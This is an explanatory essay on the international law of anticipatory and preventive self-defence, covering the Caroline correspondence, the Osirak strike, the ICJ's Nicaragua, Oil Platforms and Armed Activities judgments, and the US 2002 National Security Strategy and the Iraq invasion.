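# How states have stretched the imminence requirement for anticipatory self-defence since 2002

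## When may a state strike before it is attacked?

International law forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence. A state acts in anticipatory self-defence when it uses force against an armed attack that is imminent, meaning about to happen. Lawyers have disagreed for decades over whether the exception covers this. In 2002, the United States claimed in a new security strategy a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Much of the disagreement since then has been about what "imminent" means.

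Anticipatory self-defence falls under the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law, the *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. A state can obey every rule of the *jus in bello*, including those that protect civilians, and still have had no right to attack.

### "If an armed attack occurs"

Two provisions of the UN Charter of 1945 mainly govern when a state may use force. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an ...", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. "Collective" self-defence means coming to the aid of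 another state under attack. A state that uses the right must report at once to the Council, in what lawyers call an Article 51 letter. O'Meara (2022) notes in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* that the only other express exception to the ban is force that the Council authorises.

An armed attack is a use of force grave enough to give its victim a right of self-defence. Without one, a state has to take its grievance to the Security Council. Whether a state may strike first therefore depends on whether an attack that has not begun counts as one that "occurs" under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

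Writing in 1947, Josef Kunz thought the Charter's text was plain and that an imminent armed attack "does not suffice" to justify self-defence. Derek Bowett took the opposite view in 1958. *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell, 2014) compares the two positions. Bowett's side relies on the Charter's description of self-defence as an "inherent" right. If the right existed before the Charter, and nothing in the Charter is to "impair" it, then the older customary law survives, including any right it gave states to strike first. (Customary law is unwritten law that develops from what states do when they believe the law permits or requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.) Rosalyn Higgins, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, made a practical objection to any reading that "requires a state to passively accept its fate before it can defend itself".

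Those who agree with Kunz can reply that Bowett's reading makes the words "if an armed attack occurs" hard to explain, since the drafters could have left them out. They can also point to the danger of abuse, because an attack leaves evidence that other governments can examine, while a forecast of attack usually rests on the secret intelligence of the state that wants to strike.

Whether a state may use force against an imminent attack remains disputed. O'Meara finds credible arguments on both sides and a growing number of scholars who accept a limited right to do so. States are more divided than scholars. Tom Ruys, who surveyed their practice in 2010, found that support for such a right was becoming more common and more explicit, but that a large group of states consistently opposed it. He concluded that one could not call the right existing law. The International Court of Justice has twice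 declined to express a view.

### The *Caroline*

Anyone who relies on the older customary law has to say what it allowed. The usual answer comes from a correspondence about a steamboat.

In late 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada. A band of insurgents, most of them American citizens, occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned 45-ton American steamer, carried men and munitions to them. On the night of 29 December a British-Canadian force crossed to Schlosser, in New York State, where the steamer was docked, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Amos Durfee, an American, died in the raid, and his is the only death that the evidence clearly establishes. Later accounts added other victims, among them a cabin boy called "Little Billy", but the crew's testimony does not mention his death (Green 2006, *Docking the Caroline*).

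The United States demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied in February 1838 that the raiders had acted from "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation". Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, objected that they had faced no imminent danger, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer him. Tempers had cooled somewhat by 1839, but in November 1840 the New York authorities arrested Alexander McLeod for murder and arson in connection with the raid. *The case of Alexander McLeod* (Watt, 1931) describes him as a Canadian storekeeper and deputy sheriff. Britain protested that the raid had been a public act for which no individual could answer in a foreign court. The federal government agreed but had no legal power to take the case from New York. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International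 Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) reports that General Winfield Scott put the risk of war at fifty per cent in the autumn of 1841, though that may have been an exaggeration. A New York jury acquitted McLeod.

While that prosecution was pending, the new Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote Fox the letter that made the affair famous. In it, dated 24 April 1841, he told Fox that Britain would have to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He quoted the passage to Lord Ashburton, Britain's special envoy, on 27 July 1842. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", and maintained that the raid satisfied them. Webster did not believe it had, but they left the matter there.

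### What Webster's words require

Webster's formula contains several tests, though lawyers tend to quote it whole, as if it were one. The rest of his letter gives a fair idea of what he meant by each.

The burden of proof falls on the state that used force, since it was "for that Government to show" the necessity. It must show a necessity *of self-defence*, which excludes punishment and revenge. "Overwhelming" concerns the gravity of the danger. Some writers have taken it to mean that the survival of the state must be at stake, but Green finds that states no longer require this. Most accepted Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982 as self-defence, though nobody thought the Argentine occupation threatened Britain's existence.

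The modern requirement of necessity, under which a state may use force only if no peaceful means would work, comes from Webster's phrase "leaving no choice of means". Webster wanted proof that a warning to the people aboard was "impracticable, or would have been unavailing", and that seizing the vessel would not have been enough. On that wording, a state need not try a remedy that is plainly hopeless.

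The imminence requirement comes from the words "instant" and "no moment for deliberation" in Webster's formula, both of which concern time. The formula does not contain the word "imminent", but Stevenson had used it in 1838, when he wrote that the necessity must be "imminent and extreme". Webster's example was that the raiders must have been unable to wait for daylight. Read literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out nearly any operation that a general staff had planned, and few lawyers who invoke the formula can mean it that strictly.

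A further sentence, less often quoted, adds the requirement of proportionality. The raiders must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", because an act that necessity justifies "must be limited by that necessity". This leaves open how to judge whether force is excessive. Green finds that states mostly compare the force used with what is needed to stop the attack, but also give some weight to the scale of the attack. In 2006 Russia and Israel both applied the first measure to Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that the test leaves much room for disagreement even when states agree to use it.

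### Why a steamboat became the test, and whether it should be

In 1837 no general rule forbade states from going to war. Governments justified smaller uses of force in peacetime as self-defence, self-preservation or necessity, using the terms more or less interchangeably. Oddly, the standard test for an exception to the Charter's prohibition on force comes from a time when there was no such prohibition.

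Part of the explanation is luck. Craig Forcese, whose history of the affair Waxman reviews, says people remember it "by chance, and not design". Had Fox and his American counterpart settled the matter quickly, there would have been no exchange between Webster and Ashburton to quote. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings called the incident the *locus classicus* of the law of self-defence, and scholars have cited his article ever since. The Nuremberg tribunal then relied on Webster's formula when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Once the Charter had banned force but kept self-defence as an exception, lawyers needed a statement of the exception's limits, and Webster's was already available. It also appealed to Bowett's side because it predated the Charter.

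Webster's test is open to serious objections. It was probably stricter than the law of his own day. Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 to keep the Danish fleet from Napoleon, and the United States had sent troops into Spanish Florida a decade later, pleading self-defence; neither action would probably have met the test. Two governments also cannot make law for all the others by exchanging letters. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, said in 2001 that the case "really involved the plea of necessity" and came from a time when the law on force had a quite different basis. Occelli (2003) goes furthest, arguing in *"Sinking" the Caroline* that the correspondence created no real doctrine of imminence and that what passes for the *Caroline* doctrine is obsolete.

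The facts of the *Caroline* raid also fit poorly with anticipatory self-defence. By the time of the raid, the insurgents had held Canadian territory for weeks and had shelled the Canadian shore and boats on the river. The raiders were therefore responding, in large part, to an attack already under way. In a review of Forcese's history, *Destroying the Caroline*, Green concedes that the usual picture of the raid as a blow against a future attack is less credible than he had thought. It is also doubtful that the raid met Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of the same history, cites a historian who thought that it "hardly met the requirements".

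Despite its unsound origins, the *Caroline* formula could still be customary law if states later adopted it. Green examined whether they did. He found that states since 1945 have seldom cited the *Caroline* or Webster's words, and the International Court of Justice has never done so. But every state in his study that claimed self-defence appealed in some degree to necessity and proportionality. He concludes that the formula is not itself a rule of customary law, though it remains a useful guide to rules that are. That seems right. Necessity and proportionality are supported by abundant state practice and do not depend on the *Caroline*. Imminence has weaker support, because it matters only if a state may strike first at all, and states disagree about that.

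### Where the line falls

Writers use "anticipatory", "pre-emptive" and "preventive" in conflicting ways. O'Meara, for example, calls force against an imminent attack "pre-emptive" and uses "anticipatory" for any force against a future attack. Here, anticipatory self-defence means force against an imminent attack. Preventive self-defence means force against a threat that may develop later, when no attack is yet imminent.

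Imminence has two main readings. On the temporal reading, it means that the attack is close in time. Lubell adds that the state must be able to identify a specific attack that an enemy is preparing, and that a general suspicion of hostility is not enough. On the contextual reading, a state may weigh closeness in time together with how grave the attack would be, how probable it is and whether there will be another chance to stop it. O'Meara, who named this reading, doubts that it is yet accepted law.

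Suppose state B is hostile to state A. At one time, B's crews are fuelling missiles to launch against A; at another, B has finished missiles in a depot; and at a third, its missiles exist only as designs. Suppose too that no peaceful means would remove the danger and that A would use no more force than it needs, so the requirements of necessity and proportionality are met.

| Reading of the law | Missiles being fuelled | Missiles in store | Missiles being designed |
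|---|---|---|---|
| An attack must have begun | No, unless fuelling counts as the start of the attack | No | No |
| Temporal imminence | Yes | No | No |
| Contextual imminence | Yes | Only with evidence of a planned attack and no later chance to stop it | No |
| Preventive self-defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The depot is the hard case. Under the temporal reading, A must wait until B takes the missiles out. Under the contextual reading, A may strike the depot if it has good evidence that B has decided to attack and if the missiles, once dispersed, would be beyond A's reach. O'Meara insists that force must be the only reasonable choice at that point against a positively identified attack, and that a merely latent threat never qualifies, however terrible. These conditions are demanding, but they depend on A's judgement of B's intentions, and a state with a weak case will be tempted to stretch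 them when making that judgement.

The example also shows that an attack can be imminent when force is unnecessary. B's crews may be fuelling the missiles while a mediator is about to persuade B to stand down. More controversially, as Lubell observes, someone might argue that force is necessary now against an attack that is not imminent. The contextual reading partly meets that argument, because under it the loss of later chances to act is a reason to call an attack imminent. O'Meara accepts the implication and describes contextual imminence as a stand-in for necessity. If so, it is unclear what the word "imminent" still adds.

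### Osirak

In 1981, states had to take a position on a case close to the right-hand column. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor France had supplied to Iraq, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. A French engineer was among the dead. Israel said the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs, and its representative, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that the strike fell "well within the meaning of Article 51".

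At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda disputed Israel's claim under both bodies of law that Israel had invoked. Uganda's delegate said that the test under customary law was Webster's, and that a raid that followed months of planning and rehearsal could not meet it. The delegate also argued that the Charter required an armed attack, and that a research centre was not one. When Israel appealed to a continuing state of war with Iraq, Uganda called the notion that a state of war justifies everything "a heresy".

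Other governments based their arguments on imminence. Britain saw "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". Israel cited the jurist Humphrey Waldock in support of anticipatory action, but Iraq, as Lubell recounts, pointed out that the quotation omitted his condition that the attack be imminent. Israel told the Council that the *Caroline* case did not apply to the facts.

The evidence about the reactor did not support Israel's case. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material at the site. The reactor might have produced up to about eight kilograms of plutonium a year, the amount the agency treats as significant, but only if the Iraqis had surrounded its core with uranium. An ordinary visual inspection would have revealed this.

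On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council voted fifteen to none, with the United States in favour, to adopt *Resolution 487 (1981)* on Israel's strike on Osirak. The resolution "strongly" condemned the strike as a "clear violation of the Charter", held Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future. The General Assembly also condemned the strike. Resolution 487 quotes Article 2(4) but does not mention Article 51 or imminence, which may be why the vote could be unanimous. States could support it whether they thought self-defence required an actual attack or only an imminent one. Osirak is therefore strong evidence against preventive self-defence, but hardly any evidence on whether a state may strike first when an attack really is imminent.

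Some scholars defended Israel. *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* avoids the question of imminence by arguing that a raid confined to one reactor was not aimed at Iraq's "territorial integrity or political independence", and so did not fall under that part of Article 2(4). The Council's members had the wording of Article 2(4) before them when they found a clear violation. France, whose engineer had died, had taken the opposite view, that any attack on a foreign state's territory violates the law.

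The United States objected to Israel's strike on Iraq for two reasons, which are not equally strong. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the United States ambassador, told the Council that Israel had not exhausted the diplomatic means available to it, and she recalled President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". This objection is about necessity, and it no longer applies once diplomacy has failed. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes another statement of the American position, which cited the absence of any evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. Under that position, the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". This second objection would stand even if diplomacy had failed and Iraq had a finished bomb,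 because Israel would still have needed evidence that Iraq was planning to use it.

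## Has the International Court of Justice ruled on anticipatory self-defence?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has not ruled on anticipatory self-defence. It expressly declined to do so in 1986 and again in 2005. But its other remarks on self-defence set conditions that a first strike would have to meet, and one paragraph of its 2005 judgment appears to reject preventive force.

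### *Nicaragua* (1986)

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for arming and training the *contras*, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and for mining its ports and attacking its oil installations. The United States answered that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan attacks. Because both sides were arguing about attacks said to have already happened, the ICJ expressed no view on "the lawfulness of a response to the imminent threat of armed attack", noting in paragraph 194 of its judgment that neither side had raised the issue.

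The Court had just set imminent attacks aside when, in paragraph 195, it explained what kind of act counts as an armed attack. Sending armed bands across a border may count, while supplying rebels with weapons does not. The Court also said there that a state's right of individual self-defence depends on its "having been the victim of an armed attack". *Weapons of Legal Justification* (Naderi, 2026) relies on those words to show that the attack must come first, but the phrase only looks like such a ruling when quoted alone.

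In his dissent, the American judge Stephen Schwebel foresaw that the judgment might be misread as allowing states to defend themselves only after an armed attack. He agreed that nobody had raised the question of imminence, and wrote that any such implication was *obiter dictum*, a remark on which the decision did not depend. He also refused to read Article 51 as if it said "if, and only if, an armed attack occurs", relying on Humphrey Waldock, whom Israel had quoted to justify its attack on the Osirak reactor. Waldock thought that the drafters added Article 51 to protect regional defence pacts, and that the individual right of self-defence would have survived even if the Charter had never mentioned it.

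Waldock's example, however, was Denmark or Sweden using force to stop the illegal arrest of a fishing boat in the Baltic. Such an arrest involves force too slight to be an armed attack, so the example does not address an armed attack that has not begun. Schwebel's dissent is good authority against a literal reading of Article 51, but he did not argue for anticipatory self-defence and conceded that the issue was controversial.

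The United States lost because the Court found no armed attack by Nicaragua on its neighbours. The Court added in paragraph 237 that the American measures were also unnecessary, since they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981. Force can evidently come too late to count as self-defence, so a state that relies on a past attack to avoid arguing about imminence must still show that force was necessary when it used it.

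### Nuclear weapons (1996)

The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court replied with a non-binding advisory opinion. In paragraph 47, the ICJ (1996) said that a state may declare itself ready to use force only if using that force would be lawful. Some governments had argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court did not accept this. It said in paragraph 48 that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, but that the legality of any threat depends on the use a state has in mind.

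If owning a weapon is not in itself an unlawful threat, the missiles that state B keeps in its depot can hardly be an armed attack. The Court did not draw this conclusion, because it had not been asked what a state that feared its neighbour's weapons could do, but it is a short step from the Court's reasoning. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* applies the same reasoning to Iran, which had no nuclear weapon.

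In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court reached no definite conclusion on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, with its survival at stake. This does not exempt a government that fears for its existence from the ordinary rules. The Court was discussing which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, and did not consider when that entitlement begins. It had also said, in paragraph 41, that necessity and proportionality apply whatever the means of force.

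Schwebel, by then the Court's vice-president, again dissented. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, he objected that fifty years of state practice counted in favour of the legality of nuclear weapons, but he too was writing about the weapons rather than anticipatory self-defence.

### *Oil Platforms* (2003)

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case brought by Iran, the ICJ found by fourteen votes to two that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq War were not justified. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later American warships wrecked two Iranian platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and injured ten sailors, and the United States attacked two more groups of platforms.

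The United States had told the Court that force was the only option left "to prevent additional Iranian attacks". Its legal claim was that Iran had already attacked it, although this wording sounds anticipatory. Naderi wrongly writes that the United States admitted that no attack had taken place. The ICJ's 2003 judgment reproduces two American letters to the Security Council, one reporting the missile and the other the mine.

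The claim failed mainly for lack of proof. Paragraph 57 of the judgment puts the burden of proof on the state that used force. The American satellite pictures were not clear enough to show that Iran had missiles ready to fire in the area. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and its Arabic version left out the missile's direction. Other mines found near the one at issue carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the ICJ called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

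The United States also pointed to a pattern of Iranian attacks. Under what lawyers call the accumulation of events theory, a series of smaller attacks can together make up one armed attack. The judges found that the incidents of 1987, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack, but they did not say whether the theory is sound.

The ICJ was firmer on necessity. The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" for a state that judges in good faith what its security requires. The court replied in paragraph 73 that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. It also noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, and that the US navy had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity".

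*The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, concludes that the Court treated the law of self-defence inadequately. Judge Rosalyn Higgins fairly complained at the time that the majority never said how strong the proof had to be. Whatever the standard is, a state that struck first would find it hard to meet. The United States could not prove who had fired a missile that had already hit a ship, and it is usually harder to prove that another state is about to fire one. Contextual imminence also depends on estimates, and judges who followed paragraph 73 would make those estimates themselves.

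### The *Wall* opinion (2004) and *Armed Activities* (2005)

In 2004 the Court advised the General Assembly on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. It said in paragraph 139 that Article 51 recognises self-defence in the case of an "armed attack by one State against another State", and that Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was behind the attacks on it. The passage concerns who the attacker is and does not address whether a state may act before an attack.

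The Dutch judge Pieter Kooijmans disagreed with it. In *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (2005), he recalled his earlier objection that Article 51 requires a "previous armed attack" but does not say that it must come from a state. He pointed out that the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without mentioning a state attacker. The word "previous" is weak evidence of his view on anticipatory self-defence, because he was not discussing the timing of the attack.

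He wrote this in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Uganda. In August 1998 Ugandan troops advanced deep into Congo, and by 1 September they were at Kisangani, very far from the border. On 11 September Uganda's High Command resolved to keep them there to secure the country's "legitimate security interests", and listed five:

- to deny Sudan the use of Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda;
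- to neutralise Ugandan rebels who had been receiving help from Congo and Sudan;
- to keep the disorder in Congo from affecting Uganda's security;
- to stop attacks by the forces responsible for the Rwandan genocide;
- to be in a position to guard Uganda against "irresponsible threats of invasion".

Uganda's lawyers insisted that its operation responded to attacks that a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, had already carried out. In one of them, in June 1998, the rebels killed 33 students at a technical school. Uganda did not ask the Court to accept preventive war, and it had spoken against Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981.

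In paragraph 143, the ICJ (2005) repeated its statement from *Nicaragua* that it expressed no view on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, and added, "So it is in the present case." It then observed that the Ugandan High Command's aims were "essentially preventative" and that only one of the five responded to something that had already happened. The Court rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence because it found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' attacks. Judge Kooijmans would still have allowed Uganda to defend itself against the rebels, but only until 1 September, after which he thought its advance was no longer necessary or proportionate. Ventura, in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, reports that in 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay Congo 325 million dollars in reparations over five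 years.

### Two readings of paragraph 148

The Court has come closest to an answer in paragraph 148 of the same judgment. It said that Article 51 may justify force "only within the strict confines there laid down" and does not allow a state to use force "to protect perceived security interests beyond these parameters". It added that a concerned state has other means, in particular recourse to the Security Council.

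Many would read paragraph 148 as a rejection of preventive self-defence. The judges wrote it three years after the American strategy of 2002, and they had already said in paragraph 119 that Uganda's objectives were "not consonant with the concept of self-defence". The phrase "perceived security interests" echoes the High Command's own wording, and it would also describe a government's fear of a weapon that a rival may one day build. Paragraph 148 could also be read more broadly. The obvious "confines" in Article 51 are the words "if an armed attack occurs", and on that basis the paragraph would exclude every first strike, however imminent the attack.

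The further step is hard to reconcile with paragraph 143. The court declined there to express a view on imminent attacks, and it is unlikely to have decided the point five paragraphs later without mentioning it. The judges also did not define "these parameters". Lawyers who believe, with Bowett, that the right of self-defence extends to imminent attacks can accept all of paragraph 148, because they think such a case falls within the parameters.

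The most natural reading of the two paragraphs together is that the Court rejected preventive self-defence and left anticipatory self-defence, a separate claim, open. It is less certain how much authority the rejection carries. Uganda had disclaimed any anticipatory purpose, so the judges did not need to rule on prevention, and a government defending a preventive strike could dismiss paragraph 148 as a passing remark. But the Court placed the paragraph under the heading "findings of law" and worded it to apply to any state. The government might also say that the danger it faced was real and not merely "perceived", but it would then have to prove this under the objective test from *Oil Platforms*.

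### Why the Court has not answered

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, and states attach conditions to their consent. In *Nicaragua*, an American reservation about multilateral treaties prevented the Court from ruling on breaches of the UN Charter, so it applied customary law. The United States denied that the Court had jurisdiction even for that, and announced in a letter quoted in the 1986 judgment that it would take no further part in the case. *Oil Platforms* reached the Court only through a 1955 treaty of friendship between Iran and the United States.

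The way governments plead is probably the main reason the Court has not ruled on anticipatory self-defence. A government accused of aggression will say that it was attacked if it can, because nobody disputes the right of self-defence against an actual attack. If it pleaded an imminent attack instead, it would have to win a disputed point of law and then prove that the attack was coming. The United States and Uganda both relied on past attacks, though their evidence was poor.

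The judges have also been reluctant to decide more than a case requires. In 2005 they found "no need" to say whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, and Judge Kooijmans complained that the Court had "missed a chance" to reconsider its 1986 position on support for armed bands. This restraint is not consistent, since in the same judgment they volunteered that seizing airports hundreds of kilometres from the border would not seem proportionate. The Court needs no state's consent to give an advisory opinion, so lack of consent cannot explain the silence in those opinions either. The General Assembly could ask it about imminence directly.

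A contested case is harder to bring. In February 2024 the Court held that the Genocide Convention gave it no jurisdiction to decide whether Russia's use of force in Ukraine was lawful, although Russia had claimed self-defence. Iran could not use its 1955 treaty with the United States to bring a case over the attacks of 2025 and 2026, as it had in the case decided in 2003, because the United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty. The United States had also withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1985, while *Nicaragua* was pending.

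Because the Court has not ruled on the question, governments and scholars have reached their own conclusions. Just Security notes that the United States and others hold that customary law permits force against an imminent attack. Scholars disagree about what the same few judgments imply. *Preventive Attack* (2026) concludes that preventive force remains unlawful, but that new technology is creating pressure to rethink imminence. Naderi thinks that the Court has already excluded all force before an actual attack, and blames the contrary impression on a "snowball effect", in which writers who favour early strikes cite one another until their view resembles a rule. The warning is a good one, but it applies to both camps. Naderi says that the Court confined self-defence to "a genuine, present armed aggression", but cites an article by other scholars for this claim.

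## What did the United States claim in 2002, and who accepted it?

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush's administration claimed in its National Security Strategy that the United States could use force before it knew when or where an enemy would attack. Britain's Attorney General denied that international law contained so broad a right, and a UN panel and the UN Secretary-General later rejected it too. The United States gave the Security Council a different legal case for invading Iraq in 2003, although many accounts treat the invasion as an application of the doctrine.

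### From visible armies to hidden weapons

The White House made the claim in the strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It first argued that the threat of retaliation had been an effective defence in the Cold War, when the United States faced a cautious adversary that saw weapons of mass destruction as a last resort. It said the same threat was less likely to restrain the leaders of "rogue states", who would gamble with their people's lives, and would not work against terrorists, who sought death and had no state to lose.

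The administration said that international law had for centuries let states act against forces that presented "an imminent danger of attack", and that jurists had usually looked for a visible mobilisation. The Six-Day War of 1967 fits that description. Egypt had moved its army across the Sinai towards Israel and forced out the UN peacekeepers before Israel struck, and both the Security Council and the General Assembly rejected proposals to condemn Israel. The administration argued that terrorists and rogue states would give no such warning, because they could conceal their weapons and deliver them covertly. The United States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". The greater the threat, it said, the stronger the case for acting, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

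Those words take timing out of imminence. Even the temporal reading allows some uncertainty, since a government may know that missiles will be launched this week without knowing the day. But the administration set no limit on how far off the attack could be, and elsewhere in the chapter it said that it must stop rogue states "before they are able to threaten or use" such weapons. An enemy that cannot yet threaten anybody cannot be about to attack. In the earlier example, state A could bomb state B while the missiles were still drawings. This is preventive self-defence, although the administration called it "preemption", a word that normally implies an imminent attack. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* made the same criticism at the time.

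The administration's lawyers made a narrower claim. William Haynes, the Pentagon's General Counsel, told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2002) that international law "recognizes no difference" between the three terms, because all of them referred to force against an imminent threat. But he noted that the Pentagon's own dictionary defined a preventive war as one begun in the belief that conflict was inevitable but "not imminent". If the law always requires an imminent threat, such a war is unlawful unless the meaning of "imminent" has changed.

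Haynes thought that it arguably had. In an earlier memo, of August 2002, he had advised that a threat need not be "as demonstrably imminent" if an attack had become likelier and would do more harm. He suggested that a state could act if it

- reasonably believed that it would suffer an attack by terrorists or with weapons of mass destruction;
- had tried non-military remedies without success;
- had waited until further delay would "unreasonably increase the chances of significant harm";
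- used force proportional to the threat.

The condition about delay resembles contextual imminence, which also considers the chances a state still has to act. But Haynes did not require evidence of a particular planned attack. His precedents were also weak. He cited five American operations as proof of "the custom among nations", including the 1962 blockade of Cuba, which he called a justifiable act of self-defence. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq* (2003) points out that the United States had not invoked self-defence to justify the blockade.

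Two State Department lawyers, Taft and Buchwald (2003), conceded in *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law* that a state may not strike another merely because the other "might someday develop an ability and desire to attack it". That limit is hard to reconcile with the White House's aim of stopping rogue states before they are able to threaten anyone.

### Why the argument has no stopping point

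The administration was right that mobilisation matters only as evidence that an attack is near. Fuelled missiles matter for the same reason. If terrorists smuggle a nuclear device into a harbour, there may be nothing to see until it explodes, and a government that waits for troops to gather will act too late. The temporal reading works best when the defender can see an attack coming and still has time to stop it, and hidden weapons may remove both conditions.

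This is a good reason to accept other evidence of a coming attack, such as an intercepted order or a courier's confession, but it does not show that a state may act without such evidence. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, allowed a nation to forestall another's plans but warned it not to act on "vague and doubtful suspicions", in case it became the aggressor itself. The administration appealed to centuries of law but left out this limit.

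The argument about deterrence is also much stronger when applied to terrorists than to states. The administration itself said that rogue states wanted these weapons to blackmail the United States and keep it from resisting their aggression. A ruler who wants a weapon for bargaining presumably hopes to survive, and therefore has reason to fear retaliation. The administration linked the two cases by pointing to an "overlap" between states that sponsored terrorism and states that sought such weapons, but the chapter offers no evidence that any of those states would give one to terrorists.

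The sliding scale is the more serious difficulty. If a government multiplies the harm an attack would do by its probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million people counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand. A large enough feared harm can then justify force at almost any probability, and the date of the attack does not enter the calculation. The administration promised to weigh the consequences of acting, to aim only at "a specific threat" and not to use force in every case, but these were statements of policy. It named no minimum probability or stage of preparation for force to be lawful, so other governments had no legal threshold by which to judge its actions.

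Abram Chayes, the State Department's Legal Adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, later gave one reason why the United States had not pleaded self-defence in 1962. He accepted that "armed attack" must be broad enough to permit some anticipatory response, but wrote that stretching it to cover threatening deployments would make the use of force "essentially a question for unilateral national decision", which nobody else could intelligently criticise.

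Any such right would also belong to the other side. If A may bomb B's design office, B has reason to expect a raid and to strike A first. Brookings (2016) compares the danger to the competitive mobilisations that helped cause the First World War, and adds that a nuclear-armed state might attack on warning alone, for fear that its enemy's first strike would destroy its leadership. The administration told other nations not to use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression", but gave no test for recognising a pretext.

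### The legal case for invading Iraq

The United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq in March 2003. In the American *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003), Ambassador John Negroponte told the Security Council that its existing resolutions authorised the operation. Greenstock (2003), writing for Britain on the same day, relied entirely on Iraq's failure to disarm as the Council had required, and did not claim self-defence. Australia's letter also said the objective was to make Iraq meet its disarmament obligations.

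Lawyers call this reasoning the revival argument. In 1990 the Security Council authorised force, in Resolution 678, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 of 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire and, among other terms, required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. On the American and British view, the ceasefire suspended the authority to use force without ending it, and a serious enough breach of the terms would revive it. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach", gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The two governments said that Iraq had wasted this opportunity.

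There was some precedent for this. Negroponte recalled that when allied aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993 after an earlier breach, the Secretary-General said publicly that the strikes had a mandate from the Council. Taft and Buchwald add that France, which opposed the war in 2003, took part in those strikes. However, *The Illegality of the U.S. Policy of Preemptive Self-Defense Under International Law* (2013) cites the scholar Christine Gray as saying that other states refused to accept earlier American claims of implied authority. It also notes that the United States tried and failed to obtain an explicit resolution in 2003.

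Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, examined the revival argument in secret advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003. The *Guardian* later published the advice as *Full text: Iraq legal advice* (2005). Goldsmith thought the argument sound in principle but controversial, and saw that much depended on who decides whether a breach is serious enough. Britain had always said that only the Security Council could decide this. The United States said that each member state could judge for itself, and Goldsmith knew of no other state that agreed.

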